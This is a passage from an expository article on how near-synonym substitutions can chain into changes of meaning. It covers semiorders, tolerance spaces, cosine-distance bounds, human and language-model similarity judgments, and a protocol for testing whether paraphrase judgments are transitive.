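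They also cite experiments on borderline cases. Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier showed people a picture of five men with their heights marked, and 44.7% agreed that the man in the middle of the range, at 5 feet 11 inches, was "tall and not tall". That fits the idea of tolerant truth, whereas supervaluationists hold that such a sentence is never true. But when Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach described a woman as somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, only about 19% agreed that she was rich and not rich, and more than 55% called the sentence false. The two studies offered different sets of answers, so they are hard to compare directly. Still, a form that offers reviewers only "same meaning" and "different meaning" would hide any judgment that both apply.

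For edited texts, this approach suggests limiting how many steps one takes from a clearly acceptable version. The figure of two steps comes from the definitions, not from evidence about language. If temperatures up to five degrees apart counted as similar, two steps could cover ten degrees. The lesson for editing is that an edited text may be acceptable and still be a worse starting point than the original, so one would have to check that it is clearly acceptable in its own right before editing it further.

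### A margin, a band or a limit on steps

Epistemicists have the most direct reason to stipulate a cut-off with a safety margin, but others can arrive at the same limit. Van Rooij shows that his own system also satisfies Williamson's margin principle if one replaces "we know that" with "it is strictly true that". In the water series, with a margin of one degree, both approaches give 55 °C. So people who disagree about whether there is a hidden boundary can still agree about which texts to certify.

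Raffman's later theory (2014) offers a way to defend the exact position of such a cut-off. She argues that there are many equally permissible places to stop applying a vague word. For example, a speaker may stop calling ballerinas "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31.5. On this view, a developer who chooses 65 °C over 64 °C has to show only that 65 °C is permissible.

Both supervaluationism and the logic of strict and tolerant truth support a band of undecided cases. A supervaluationist would exclude the texts in the band, because it is not true that they are acceptable. Someone who recognises tolerant truth could include them where mistakes do little harm, such as in rewording a hotel review, but exclude them from instructions for sterilising a bottle.

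A limit on the number of steps follows most naturally from degree theories and non-transitive logic. Under degree theories, losses keep adding up however often someone approves the text along the way, whereas non-transitive logic allows the count to restart after a fresh check that the text is clearly acceptable. Contextualism supports none of the three practices in particular and is more relevant to how to collect the judgments behind them.

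In the water series, a cut-off at 65 °C and a limit of 35 steps allow the same versions. The two rules differ once steps vary in size or edits can undo one another. A cut-off depends only on what the final text means, so it requires a way to measure meaning. Software can enforce a limit on steps by counting edits, but it will then reject a text that has returned to its original wording after 36 edits.

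None of these theories makes it easy to judge a whole series in order. Zardini imagines 1,000 trees whose heights run from 25 feet down to 15, where each looks as tall as the next. An observer must say, tree by tree, whether each is at least 20 feet tall. The question is precise, but she still has to change her answer somewhere, and she has no good reason to change it at one tree rather than the next. Zardini concludes that, even on his own theory, nobody forced to answer every question in such a series can justify all of their answers. A more exact definition of "same meaning" would therefore not solve the problem for reviewers who can't see the difference between neighbouring versions. It is probably better to show them versions from scattered points in the series and to let them decline to answer.

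## Modelling "close enough" with semiorders, tolerance spaces and distances

Someone must define which words or texts count as close before software can apply a cut-off or a limit on steps. Mathematicians have three main ways to do this: an ordering with a threshold, a list of the pairs that count as close, and a numerical distance. With any of them, A can be close to B and B to C while A is not close to C. They differ in the data they require and in how much we can learn from them about a long series of edits.

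### Just-noticeable differences and cups of coffee

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of perception, used the just-noticeable difference to explain why people fail to tell very close quantities apart. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, defines this difference for a stimulus of intensity i as the smallest increase δ(i) for which a person recognises i + δ(i) as higher than i. Fechner's concept is statistical, because someone may notice a given difference on one trial and miss it on the next.

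The American psychologist Duncan Luce wanted a simpler, non-statistical version for economics. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive: if a buyer has no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, she has none between A and C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) pointed out that this assumption requires people to discriminate perfectly between more and less desirable things.

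In Luce's counterexample, a coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar to five. We prepare 401 cups of coffee, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup i contains (1 + i/100)x grams of sugar, where x is the weight of one cube, so each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

Suppose she has a preference only when two cups differ by more than half a cube. She is then indifferent between cup 0 and every cup up to cup 50, but prefers cup 0 to cup 51. As with Dummett's clock hand, this involves no paradox.

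### Semiorders

Luce called an ordering of this kind a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified his axioms to three. Let x P y mean that x is noticeably greater than y. Then for any items x, y, z and w:

1. Not x P x. Nothing is noticeably greater than itself.
2. If x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y. If two pairs each differ noticeably and they exchange their smaller members, at least one of the new pairs also differs noticeably.
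3. If x P y and y P z, then x P w or w P z. If three items descend in noticeable steps, any fourth item is noticeably below the top one or noticeably above the bottom one.

Two items are indistinguishable, written x I y, when neither is noticeably greater than the other. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. The relation P, "noticeably greater than", is always transitive, so if x is noticeably greater than y, and y than z, then x is noticeably greater than z.

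Van Rooij contrasts semiorders with a stricter kind of ordering, in which x P y implies that any third item z is either noticeably below x or noticeably above y. Under that condition, indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. The coffee drinker's preferences violate this condition, because she can tell cup 0 from cup 60 but cannot tell cup 30 from either.

Scott and Suppes also proved a theorem that connects the axioms with numbers. In Suzuki's wording, a relation P on a finite set is a semiorder if and only if there is a score u such that, for a fixed positive threshold δ,

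x P y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

So x and y are indistinguishable exactly when |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ δ. Every substitution table is finite, so the theorem applies to any table whose links fit the axioms. The proof constructs the score by merging perfect substitutes into one item, putting the resulting items in order and giving each a number in turn. Someone with only "noticeably hotter" and "not noticeably hotter" judgments can therefore derive a score from them.

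The score need not be a physical measurement in grams or degrees. Luce allowed the just-noticeable difference to vary along the scale. If people notice extra sugar only when the amount rises by more than 10%, the threshold in grams grows with the amount already in the coffee, but it is constant if the score is the logarithm of the amount.

The score is also not unique. Suppose that, of the six temperature words, only neighbours are near-synonyms, and set the threshold at 1. The scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "boiling" down to "cold" fit these judgments, because neighbours differ by 1 and all other pairs by more. The scores 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 fit equally well. "Boiling" is five thresholds from "cold" on the first scoring and three on the second, and any figure from just over two up to five would fit the judgments. A table of yes-or-no entries is therefore weak evidence about how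 far apart the ends of a chain are.

### Why meaning needs more than one score

A single score works for temperature because every change moves up or down the same scale. Van Rooij mentions the argument that "cleverer than" is only a partial order, because people can be clever in several respects.

Whole sentences have the same problem, and a short proof shows that no choice of score can solve it. Start again from "Several guests got rather annoyed in the warm room", and make three versions by changing one word each time:

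- "Many guests got rather annoyed in the warm room"
- "Several guests got rather angry in the warm room"
- "Several guests got rather annoyed in the hot room"

Suppose an editor accepts one such change but not two. Then each version is close to the original, but no two versions are close to each other, because they differ in two places. If scores could represent these judgments, all three versions would have to score within δ of the original, in an interval of length 2δ. But three scores that are all more than δ apart span more than 2δ. So no single score with a fixed threshold fits these judgments, even though they are reasonable.

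A developer can still use a semiorder if the task depends on only one aspect of the text. For example, to certify a program that decides whether a sentence describes water hot enough to scald, she may only need to score each version by the temperature it describes. If several aspects matter, she can give each its own score and threshold, and count two texts as close when they are close in every aspect. The combined relation no longer comes from a single ordering, but it is still reflexive and symmetric.

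### Tolerance spaces

The British mathematician E. C. Zeeman studied relations of this kind in work on the brain and visual perception. In Zeeman's definition, which Arbib (1967) gives in *Tolerance Automata*, a tolerance on a set is any reflexive and symmetric relation, and a tolerance space is a set with a tolerance on it. Arbib's examples include points on a plane that are less than a fixed distance apart, and points in the visual field that a viewer can't tell apart. *Tolerance spaces* (2012) traces the idea back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who between 1895 and 1912 wrote about sequences of almost identical sensations.

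A tolerance space requires only a list of the pairs that count as close, without scores or an ordering. A substitution table nearly provides such a list, but it may allow one word to replace another without allowing the reverse. Adding every missing reverse link gives the smallest tolerance that contains all of the table's links. A more cautious developer could instead keep only the links that already run both ways.

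#### Classes that overlap

An equivalence relation divides a set into separate classes. The nearest counterpart for a tolerance is the tolerance class, a term Hryniewiecki (1991) uses in *Relations of Tolerance*. The members of a tolerance class are all close to one another, and no element outside it is close to all of them. Every close pair belongs to at least one tolerance class, and the classes together cover the whole set, but they can overlap.

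If temperature words are close only to their neighbours, the tolerance classes are the five pairs boiling–hot, hot–warm, warm–lukewarm, lukewarm–cool and cool–cold. "Warm" belongs to two classes. Transitive closure, which relates any two words joined by a chain of close pairs, puts all six words in a single class.

There is also an equivalence relation that is stricter than near-synonymy. Scott and Suppes treat two items in a semiorder as perfect substitutes if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same things. "Warm" and "lukewarm" fail this test, because "hot" is close to "warm" but not to "lukewarm". The three ways of grouping the words give very different results:

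| Rule for grouping | Result for the six words |
|---|---|
| Same near-synonyms | Six classes of one word |
| All close to one another | Five overlapping pairs |
| Joined by a chain | One class of six words |

Of these groupings, only the tolerance classes preserve the original judgments. Hryniewiecki proves that two tolerances with the same classes are the same tolerance, so the list of classes determines every link. Closure loses this information. If words two places apart also counted as close, the tolerance classes would change from five pairs to four overlapping triples, but the closure would still be one class of six.

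Tolerance classes also suggest a safe way to allow repeated substitution. If every replacement for a word comes from the same class, the last word is close to the first after any number of replacements, because all members of the class are close to one another. An ordinary list of substitutes lacks this property, since the list for "warm" contains both "hot" and "lukewarm", which are not close. The drawback of using classes is that someone has to choose between {hot, warm} and {warm, lukewarm} whenever "warm" occurs, and either choice excludes an acceptable substitute.

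#### Steps, components and boundaries

Arbib defines a distance on a tolerance space as the smallest number of close steps that lead from one item to another. "Boiling" and "cold" are five steps apart. An item's component is everything that can be reached from it by such steps, which is the same as its class under transitive closure.

A step between whole texts can be defined in different ways. Arbib extends a tolerance from single symbols to strings by treating two strings as close when they have the same length and the symbols in each position are close. The perturbation sets that Bouri and colleagues use have this form, except that closeness may hold in only one direction. Under this definition, "Many guests got very angry in the hot room" is one step from the original sentence, although four words have changed. Limiting the number of such steps therefore restricts chains but not accumulation.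 If a step is instead a single substitution, the sentence about the guests is four steps from the original and "The water is cold" is five steps from "The water is boiling", so the same limit restricts both accumulation and chains.

Arbib's definitions also clarify a possible objection from an auditor, that a perturbation set leaves out a text nearly the same as one it includes. He defines the closure of a set as everything close to at least one member. This is a single step outwards, unlike transitive closure. For the set "boiling", "hot" and "warm", it adds "lukewarm". Taking the closure again adds "cool", and the process stops only when the set contains all six words. In general, a set that contains everything close to its members must consist of whole components. The objection therefore applies to every set that contains only part of a component, and it is not by itself a reason to move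 the boundary.

The interior of a set consists of the members whose near neighbours all belong to the set. In the set of three words, "boiling" and "hot" are in the interior and "warm" is not. Cobreros and colleagues use the interior and the closure to distinguish strict from tolerant truth. A word applies strictly to the interior and tolerantly to the closure.

### Distances

A tolerance treats a barely acceptable substitute and an almost perfect one alike. A distance tells them apart by giving each pair a number. Mathematicians call a distance d a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only between an item and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality:

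d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y).

In other words, a detour through z is never shorter than the direct route. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that "closer than ε" defines a tolerance in any metric space, so a developer can always derive a list of close pairs from distances.

Distances also limit how far a series of edits can go. If each of n steps has size e, then by the triangle inequality the last item is at most n × e from the first. Five steps of 0.2 can reach a distance of 1.0, but only if they all point in the same direction. If each step is at right angles to all the others, Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance of √n × e, or about 0.45 here. Steps can also cancel out and lead back to the start.

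Right angles are a reasonable first guess for unrelated edits, because random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But someone trying to change the meaning or make a classifier fail can look for substitutions that all move the text in the same direction. A limit meant to withstand attack should therefore assume that the edits add up to n × e, unless the representation rules that out.

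The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, since d(x, y) is at least d(x, z) − d(z, y). If an edited text is 0.9 from the original and the next edit moves it by 0.2, the new version is still at least 0.7 from the original. A text that has drifted far from the original therefore can't return to it in one small edit.

#### Distances between whole texts

How the edits add up depends on how the program turns word vectors into a representation of the text. Suppose each of the four substitutions in the sentence about the guests moves a word vector by 0.5.

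- If the program joins the word vectors end to end, each substitution changes its own set of coordinates. The changes are always at right angles, and the total distance is √4 × 0.5 = 1.0.
- If the program adds the word vectors together, the changes can line up, and the distance can reach 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.
- If the program averages them over the nine words of the sentence, the distance is at most 2.0 ÷ 9, or about 0.22. In a text of 900 words, the same four substitutions could move the average by at most about 0.002.

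So if a distance grows only with the square root of the number of edits, this may be because the vectors are joined end to end, and not because the changes of meaning are unrelated. All four substitutions in the example strengthen the claim, but the joined vectors would give the same distance if two of them had weakened it. An average has a different weakness, because a fixed threshold allows more substitutions as the text gets longer.

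#### Cosine similarity

Programs that compare word vectors often use cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it.

Many programs turn this into a "cosine distance" by subtracting it from 1. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, warns that the result is not a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. The angle itself is a metric. If we scale all the vectors to length one, their tips lie on a sphere, and the angle between two vectors is the length of the shortest arc between their tips. A route through a third point on the sphere can't be shorter than that arc.

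If x has similarity a to z, and z has similarity b to y, Schubert shows that the similarity of x to y is at least

cos(arccos a + arccos b) = ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose a table includes any substitute with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the word it replaces, which corresponds to an angle of at most 36.9 degrees. After two replacements the angle can be 73.7 degrees, and the formula gives a similarity as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Treating cosine distance as a metric would wrongly put the minimum at 0.6, because the two distances of 0.2 add up to 0.4. After three replacements the angle can exceed 110 degrees, which makes the similarity negative.

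A stricter threshold delays the fall, as these lowest possible similarities show:

| Similarity required at each step | Largest angle per step | After two steps | After three steps | After four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.84 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

To guarantee a similarity of at least 0.8 between the first and last items, each step must have a similarity of at least 0.949 in a two-step chain and at least 0.992 in a five-step chain. Few words are likely to have substitutes that close, so guaranteeing this for a long chain could leave the table almost empty.

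These figures are worst cases. If both steps have a similarity of exactly 0.8, Schubert's limits allow the first and last items to have a similarity anywhere from 0.28 to 1. Steps at right angles on the sphere give the middle of that range, 0.64. The lowest value requires both steps to go in the same direction along a single arc, and the vocabulary may have no word at the far end. In data without negative coordinates, such as word counts, the similarity can't fall below 0. A program that has both the first and last items can measure their similarity directly, so the worst-case formula is useful for texts that haven't been generated yet.

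Cosine is also an unreliable measure of whether meaning has changed. Programs often learn word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and since "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, their vectors can be close together. The vectors behind Jia and colleagues' table avoid this problem by keeping antonyms apart. With ordinary vectors, a single step can pass a strict threshold and still reverse the meaning, and arithmetic on angles will not detect the reversal.

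### Choosing a model

The choice depends mainly on what data a developer has and how many aspects of the text matter. A semiorder suits a task that involves only one graded quality, such as temperature or the strength of praise in a review. Its axioms can be used to check whether judges are responding only to that quality. If one text is close to three others, no two of which are close to each other, the judges are responding to something else as well. Luce's model leaves out the uncertainty that Fechner's statistical approach includes. With a fixed threshold, a drinker always detects a difference of 0.51 of a cube and never one of 0.49, whereas a real drinker would sometimes detect either difference and sometimes miss it.

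A tolerance space is the safest choice when the only data is a list of acceptable substitutes, because it assumes nothing about order or size, only that closeness works in both directions. It is enough for finding chains, counting steps and identifying groups of mutually interchangeable words, but it can't show whether five steps make a large or negligible change. Two lists with the same links have the same tolerance classes even if one contains only excellent synonyms and the other only borderline ones.

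Only a distance can limit the total change in a text that nobody has examined, which makes it attractive for certification. But the limit applies to the vectors, so its usefulness depends on how well they represent the differences that matter for the task. Psychologists have also found that people's similarity judgments sometimes violate the axioms of a metric. A developer can combine the models, for example by using distances to propose substitutes, asking people to approve each pair, and treating the approved pairs as a tolerance space.

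None of the three models can represent substitutions that work in only one direction. "The poodle barked" supports "The dog barked", but not the reverse, and because all three treat closeness as symmetric, they have to accept both replacements or neither. A single list of word pairs also cannot account for what a text is for. To account for that, a developer needs a separate relation for each kind of text, or must compare whole sentences instead of words.

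## Testing whether people's judgments of paraphrase are transitive

All of these models have to start from someone's judgments of which texts are close. Experiments would have to test whether those judgments are transitive, although the way linguists define paraphrase already suggests that they are not.

### Quasi-paraphrases

Logicians require a paraphrase to have exactly the same meaning as the original, whereas linguists accept an approximate match. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) use the term "quasi-paraphrases" for sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. By this definition, "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" are paraphrases, though only the second sounds like a complaint.

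Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. Some barely affect the meaning, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Others take more liberties:

- a near-synonym: "Chris is slim" becomes "Chris is skinny";
- a rough numerical equivalent: "32 miles from here" becomes "around 30 minutes from here";
- an action's possible result: "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube";
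- a change of modality: "Google must buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube".

The last two examples form a chain. "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" is a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", which is a quasi-paraphrase of "Google must buy YouTube". But the first sentence reports a negotiation that may fail, and the last states an obligation.

To see whether people accept such changes, Bhagat and Hovy applied nearly every kind to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether each result was a paraphrase. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, 80% of changes of modality and 70% of replacements by a possible result, but only 30% of swaps between a device and its user, such as "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Each percentage comes from only 20 judgments,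 and each judgment concerns a sentence with a single change.

### Cutting a graded scale

Other researchers ask how similar two sentences are instead of whether they are paraphrases. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale used in a yearly competition on semantic textual similarity. Two sentences score 5 if they mean the same thing, 4 if only unimportant details differ, and 3 if something important differs or is missing. They score 2 if they share only some details, 1 if they share only a topic, and 0 if they are unrelated. Usually five online workers rate each pair, and the official score is the average of their ratings.

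A developer who needs a yes-or-no answer can count every pair that scores at least 4 as a paraphrase. The competition's guide illustrates a score of 4 with "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" (A) and "Two boys are playing a video game" (B). Let C be "Two children are playing a video game", and suppose the average scores are 4.2 for A–B, 4.0 for B–C and 3.6 for A–C. The developer would then accept A–B and B–C but reject A–C.

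Moving the cut-off to 3.5 would make this triple transitive but would make others fail. For any three texts, transitivity fails when the cut-off is higher than the lowest of the three scores but no higher than the middle one. A triple is transitive at every cut-off only if its two lowest scores are equal. Averages on a fine scale are rarely equal, so almost every triple fails at some cut-off.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 language researchers to rate how similar in meaning "Someone is grating a carrot" is to "A woman is grating an orange food". The scores ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 and averaged 2.4. Wang and colleagues also had four trained annotators rate about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs, many of them chosen because disagreement was likely. The standard deviation of the four scores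 was above 0.5 for 40% of the pairs. Earlier research on a related task found that such disagreements often persist when more people rate each pair or see more context, which suggests that carelessness is not the only cause.

### Do similarity judgments behave like distances?

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that any distance could represent judgments of similarity. He argued first that people can judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A. He asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of the countries in each pair reversed between the groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

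Tversky explained this with a model that compares features. If A and B are the sets of features of the items a and b, then

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term covers the features that both items have, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. People attend more to the item they are asked about, so α is larger than β. Suppose two countries share features worth 5, the small one has others worth 2, and the large one has others worth 8. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the small country's similarity to the large one is 5 − 1 − 0.8 = 3.2, but the large country's similarity to the small one is 5 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model predicts no asymmetry if people rate how similar two things are to each other, which is a good reason to word questions about paraphrase that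 way.

Tversky also questioned the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In an example based on William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics (in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Tversky concluded that similarity is not transitive, but he was more cautious about the triangle inequality. Ratings of 2, 2 and 9 for the three differences seem to violate it, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it. Unless we know where zero lies on the raters' scale, we can't tell which numbers to use. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati (1982) therefore used drawings of house plants, faces and other figures to test the inequality together with a further assumption about how distances add up along a line.

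#### Word association

Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, found similar patterns when people named the first word that another word brought to mind. "Asteroid" often prompts "belt", and "belt" often prompts "buckle", but "asteroid" hardly ever prompts "buckle". They report that such cases are typical. They also found that in 86% of 45,063 associated pairs, one word prompted the other at least ten times as often as the reverse. In one such pair, "keg" prompts "beer" far more often than "beer" prompts "keg".

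*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) replied that people who name a word are choosing among competitors, so their choices can be lopsided even if the distances between words are not. In one of the paper's models, "baby" is the 22nd closest word to "stork", but "stork" is only the 9,279th closest to "baby". The paper combined distances with a choice rule that Luce proposed in 1959, in which a word's chance of being named depends on how similar it is to the prompt compared with its rivals. Two of the paper's three models then predicted the direction of the lopsided associations about as well as Griffiths and colleagues' model.

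Jones and colleagues also questioned whether association data can test the triangle inequality. If nobody answers "buckle" to "asteroid", that doesn't show how far apart the words are. When the researchers kept only the 80,212 triples in which people had made all three associations, stronger A–B and B–C links tended to go with a stronger A–C link. In any case, association is poor evidence about paraphrase, because nobody would replace "keg" with "beer".

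#### A direct test

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, collected ratings for all three pairs in each triple from the same people. They assumed, following the psychologist Roger Shepard, that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

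Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C).

In the study, 431 people recruited online rated similarity from 1 to 9, and the ratings were converted to a scale of 0 to 1. If someone rates A–B and B–C at 5, both similarities are 0.5, so A–C must be at least 0.25, which is a rating of 3. Random ratings would break this rule 25% of the time. Violations were significantly more common than that in 4 of 19 triples of countries and 10 of 21 triples of other things. Among participants, 59% broke the rule for razor, knife and fork, and 41% broke it for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia.

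The triples were chosen to produce violations, so the results show that violations happen but not how often they would occur in an ordinary list. The test also depends on the exponential formula.

#### Changing the basis of comparison

Defenders of distance can reply that people change what they compare from one pair to the next. Suppose the distances for our three countries are as follows:

| Pair | By location | By politics | Average |
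|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica–Cuba | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Cuba–Russia | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Jamaica–Russia | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Each column satisfies the triangle inequality. Someone who judges the first pair by location, the second by politics and the third by the average gets 1, 1 and 8.5, which violate it. Yearsley and colleagues object that this explains violations only after the fact unless there is an independent way to predict which basis people will use. That is a fair objection to a psychological theory, but a developer can avoid the problem by telling raters what to compare.

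Even if a distance satisfies the triangle inequality, applying a cut-off to it can give a yes-or-no relation that isn't transitive. So a failure of transitivity is much weaker evidence against a distance than a failure of the triangle inequality is.

### Extending paraphrase labels by transitivity

Some researchers create training data by assuming that paraphrase is transitive. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, used about 404,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. Two questions count as duplicates if the same answer would serve for both. This definition is transitive, but people may not apply it consistently.

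Chen and colleagues treated each question as a point and each label as a positive or negative link. They inferred that any two questions joined by a chain of positive links were paraphrases. If a negative link connected two groups of paraphrases, they inferred that no question in one group was a paraphrase of any in the other. These inferences produced more than 114,000 new paraphrase pairs and 137,000 new non-paraphrase pairs.

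They also found 90 contradictions, which were pairs labelled as different although a chain of positive links joined them. Chen and colleagues treated all 90 as probable mislabellings and changed them to paraphrases. Their published list shows that this was sometimes right and sometimes wrong:

- "What is the color of the sun?" and "What is the colour of the Sun?" are obviously the same question, so the original label was a mistake.
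- "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?" need different answers, so the original label was correct and at least one link in the chain was not.
- "What superpower would you like to have?" and "What superpower would you not want, and why?" ask for opposite things.

Finding only ninety contradictions among so many pairs is weaker evidence for transitivity than it may seem, because a contradiction can appear only where somebody labeled the two ends of a chain directly. Chen and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there were. Nobody judged the 114,000 inferred paraphrases, and asking people about a random sample of them would give a much better estimate of how often transitivity fails.

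The training results don't settle the matter either, because most of the gain appeared on test labels that relied on the same assumption as the training labels. A classifier trained on the extended and corrected data scored 94.2% on a test set extended and corrected in the same way, while one trained on the original data scored 89.7%. On the original test labels, training on the extended and corrected data raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.0%.

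### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask language models whether two texts mean the same thing. Recent work often has to handle possible failures of transitivity without measuring them. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) requires an equivalence relation to sort texts by meaning. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model's yes-or-no judgments of similarity, acknowledges that they may not be transitive, and groups together all texts connected by a chain of "yes" judgments. This gives a definite grouping but overrides any "no" the model would give for two texts in the same group.

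*Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small model, which judges whether one text implies another, to merge equivalent answers to factual questions. An audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% were clearly wrong. A wrong merge can come from one bad judgment or from a chain of passable ones, and the 8% figure doesn't separate the two.

Direct tests of transitivity have concentrated on preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) counts a failure when a model prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. It reports failure rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% for four older models that judged the quality of texts, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one failure.

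These rates don't carry over to paraphrase. A cycle of preferences is a mistake by the judge, but a judge may be right to accept "hot" for "boiling" and "warm" for "hot" while rejecting "warm" for "boiling". Symmetry is a fairer test of consistency, at least for contradiction, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models identified 49 of 495 contradictions in only one direction.

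The order of two options can also affect which one a model chooses. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented each pair of situations in both orders. In one set of choices, Llama 4 followed a consistent ranking when the pairs were shown in their original order, but not when they were reversed.

### Running a three-way test

Since published results can't show whether a particular relation is transitive, a developer has to test it. The test asks about A–B, B–C and A–C, and takes four steps:

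1. Fix the question. Raters need to know what the text is for and which differences matter. *C-STS* (2023) shows one way to do this, by having annotators rate similarity with respect to a stated condition. A large green ball and a small green avocado score the minimum for the size of the object, though they would presumably do better for colour.
2. Choose the triples. Some should be a random sample of the chains in the developer's list, to estimate how often transitivity fails. Others can be ones that look risky. The results for the two sets should be kept apart.
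3. Ask the same person about all three pairs. Shuffling them among other questions makes it harder to remember earlier answers, and reversing the order for half the raters reveals order effects.
4. Count the failures. Two acceptances and one rejection are a failure, and three acceptances are a pass. A triple with fewer than two acceptances shows nothing about transitivity and should be left out of the count.

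Suppose 200 triples give 90 passes, 30 failures and 80 uninformative results. The failure rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%, because the uninformative results are excluded.

#### Separating noise from real failures

Even a perfectly transitive relation will produce failures if raters make mistakes. Suppose all three texts in every triple really are equivalent, and a rater gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The expected failure rate is then

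3e / (1 + 2e).

An error rate of 5% would produce a failure rate of 13.6%, and an error rate of 10% would produce one of 25%, so a failure rate of 25% could come entirely from noise. The developer can estimate the error rate, e, by asking about some pairs twice, because the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 9.5% when e is 5%.

Repeating the triples that failed is more informative. If the relation is transitive, at least one answer in a failed triple was a mistake, so the chance of getting the same three answers again is at most e(1 − e)², or 4.5% when the error rate e is 5%. If the failure was real, the chance is (1 − e)³, or 86%. These figures assume that every pair is equally easy to judge. On a borderline pair, a rater may answer almost at random and a failure might recur about half the time, so such pairs need more repetitions.

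*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) takes a more formal approach to language models' preferences. It compares models of noisy but transitive choice with one that places no such limit on the answers, and calculates which the data support. In one of the transitive models, each answer comes from a consistent ranking drawn at random. The counterpart for paraphrase is a rater who draws at random from several ways of sorting the texts into groups. If p(A, B) is the probability that she accepts A–B, then

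p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1.

If a person's judgments are transitive and she accepts A–B and B–C as paraphrases 90% of the time each, she must accept A–C at least 80% of the time. A rate clearly below that is evidence that her judgments are not transitive.

The same formula applies to a group of people who each sort the texts in their own way. A majority vote can be non-transitive even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one rater thinks A, B and C all mean the same, a second groups only A with B, and a third groups only B with C. Two of the three accept A–B and two accept B–C, but only one accepts A–C. That share is exactly the minimum the formula allows, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Researchers should therefore count failures of transitivity for each rater separately before combining the answers.

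#### Reading the failures and extending the test

If a failure of transitivity recurs in repeated tests, someone should read the three texts. If the raters took the middle one in two different senses, as can happen with "charge", putting the words in full sentences may fix this. More context won't help if the raters took it in the same sense both times, as they would with "warm".

A list can also pass every test of two neighbouring links and still fail over a longer chain. Raters may accept A–C, which was not on the list, and then reject A–D. *TransClean* (2025), which is about records from different databases that may describe the same thing, avoids this by checking every pair implied by the links in each group. A group of 11 texts joined by 10 links contains 55 pairs, so a full check means asking raters about another 45. For larger groups, a developer can test a random sample of the implied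 pairs and record how many links separate the two texts in each, to see how quickly agreement falls as chains get longer.

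## Finding and handling chains in a synonym table

Raters can judge only a sample of the chains in a substitution table, but a program can search the whole table for chains. It treats the table as a graph in which each word is a point and a link joins two words if the table allows one to replace the other.

### Searching the graph

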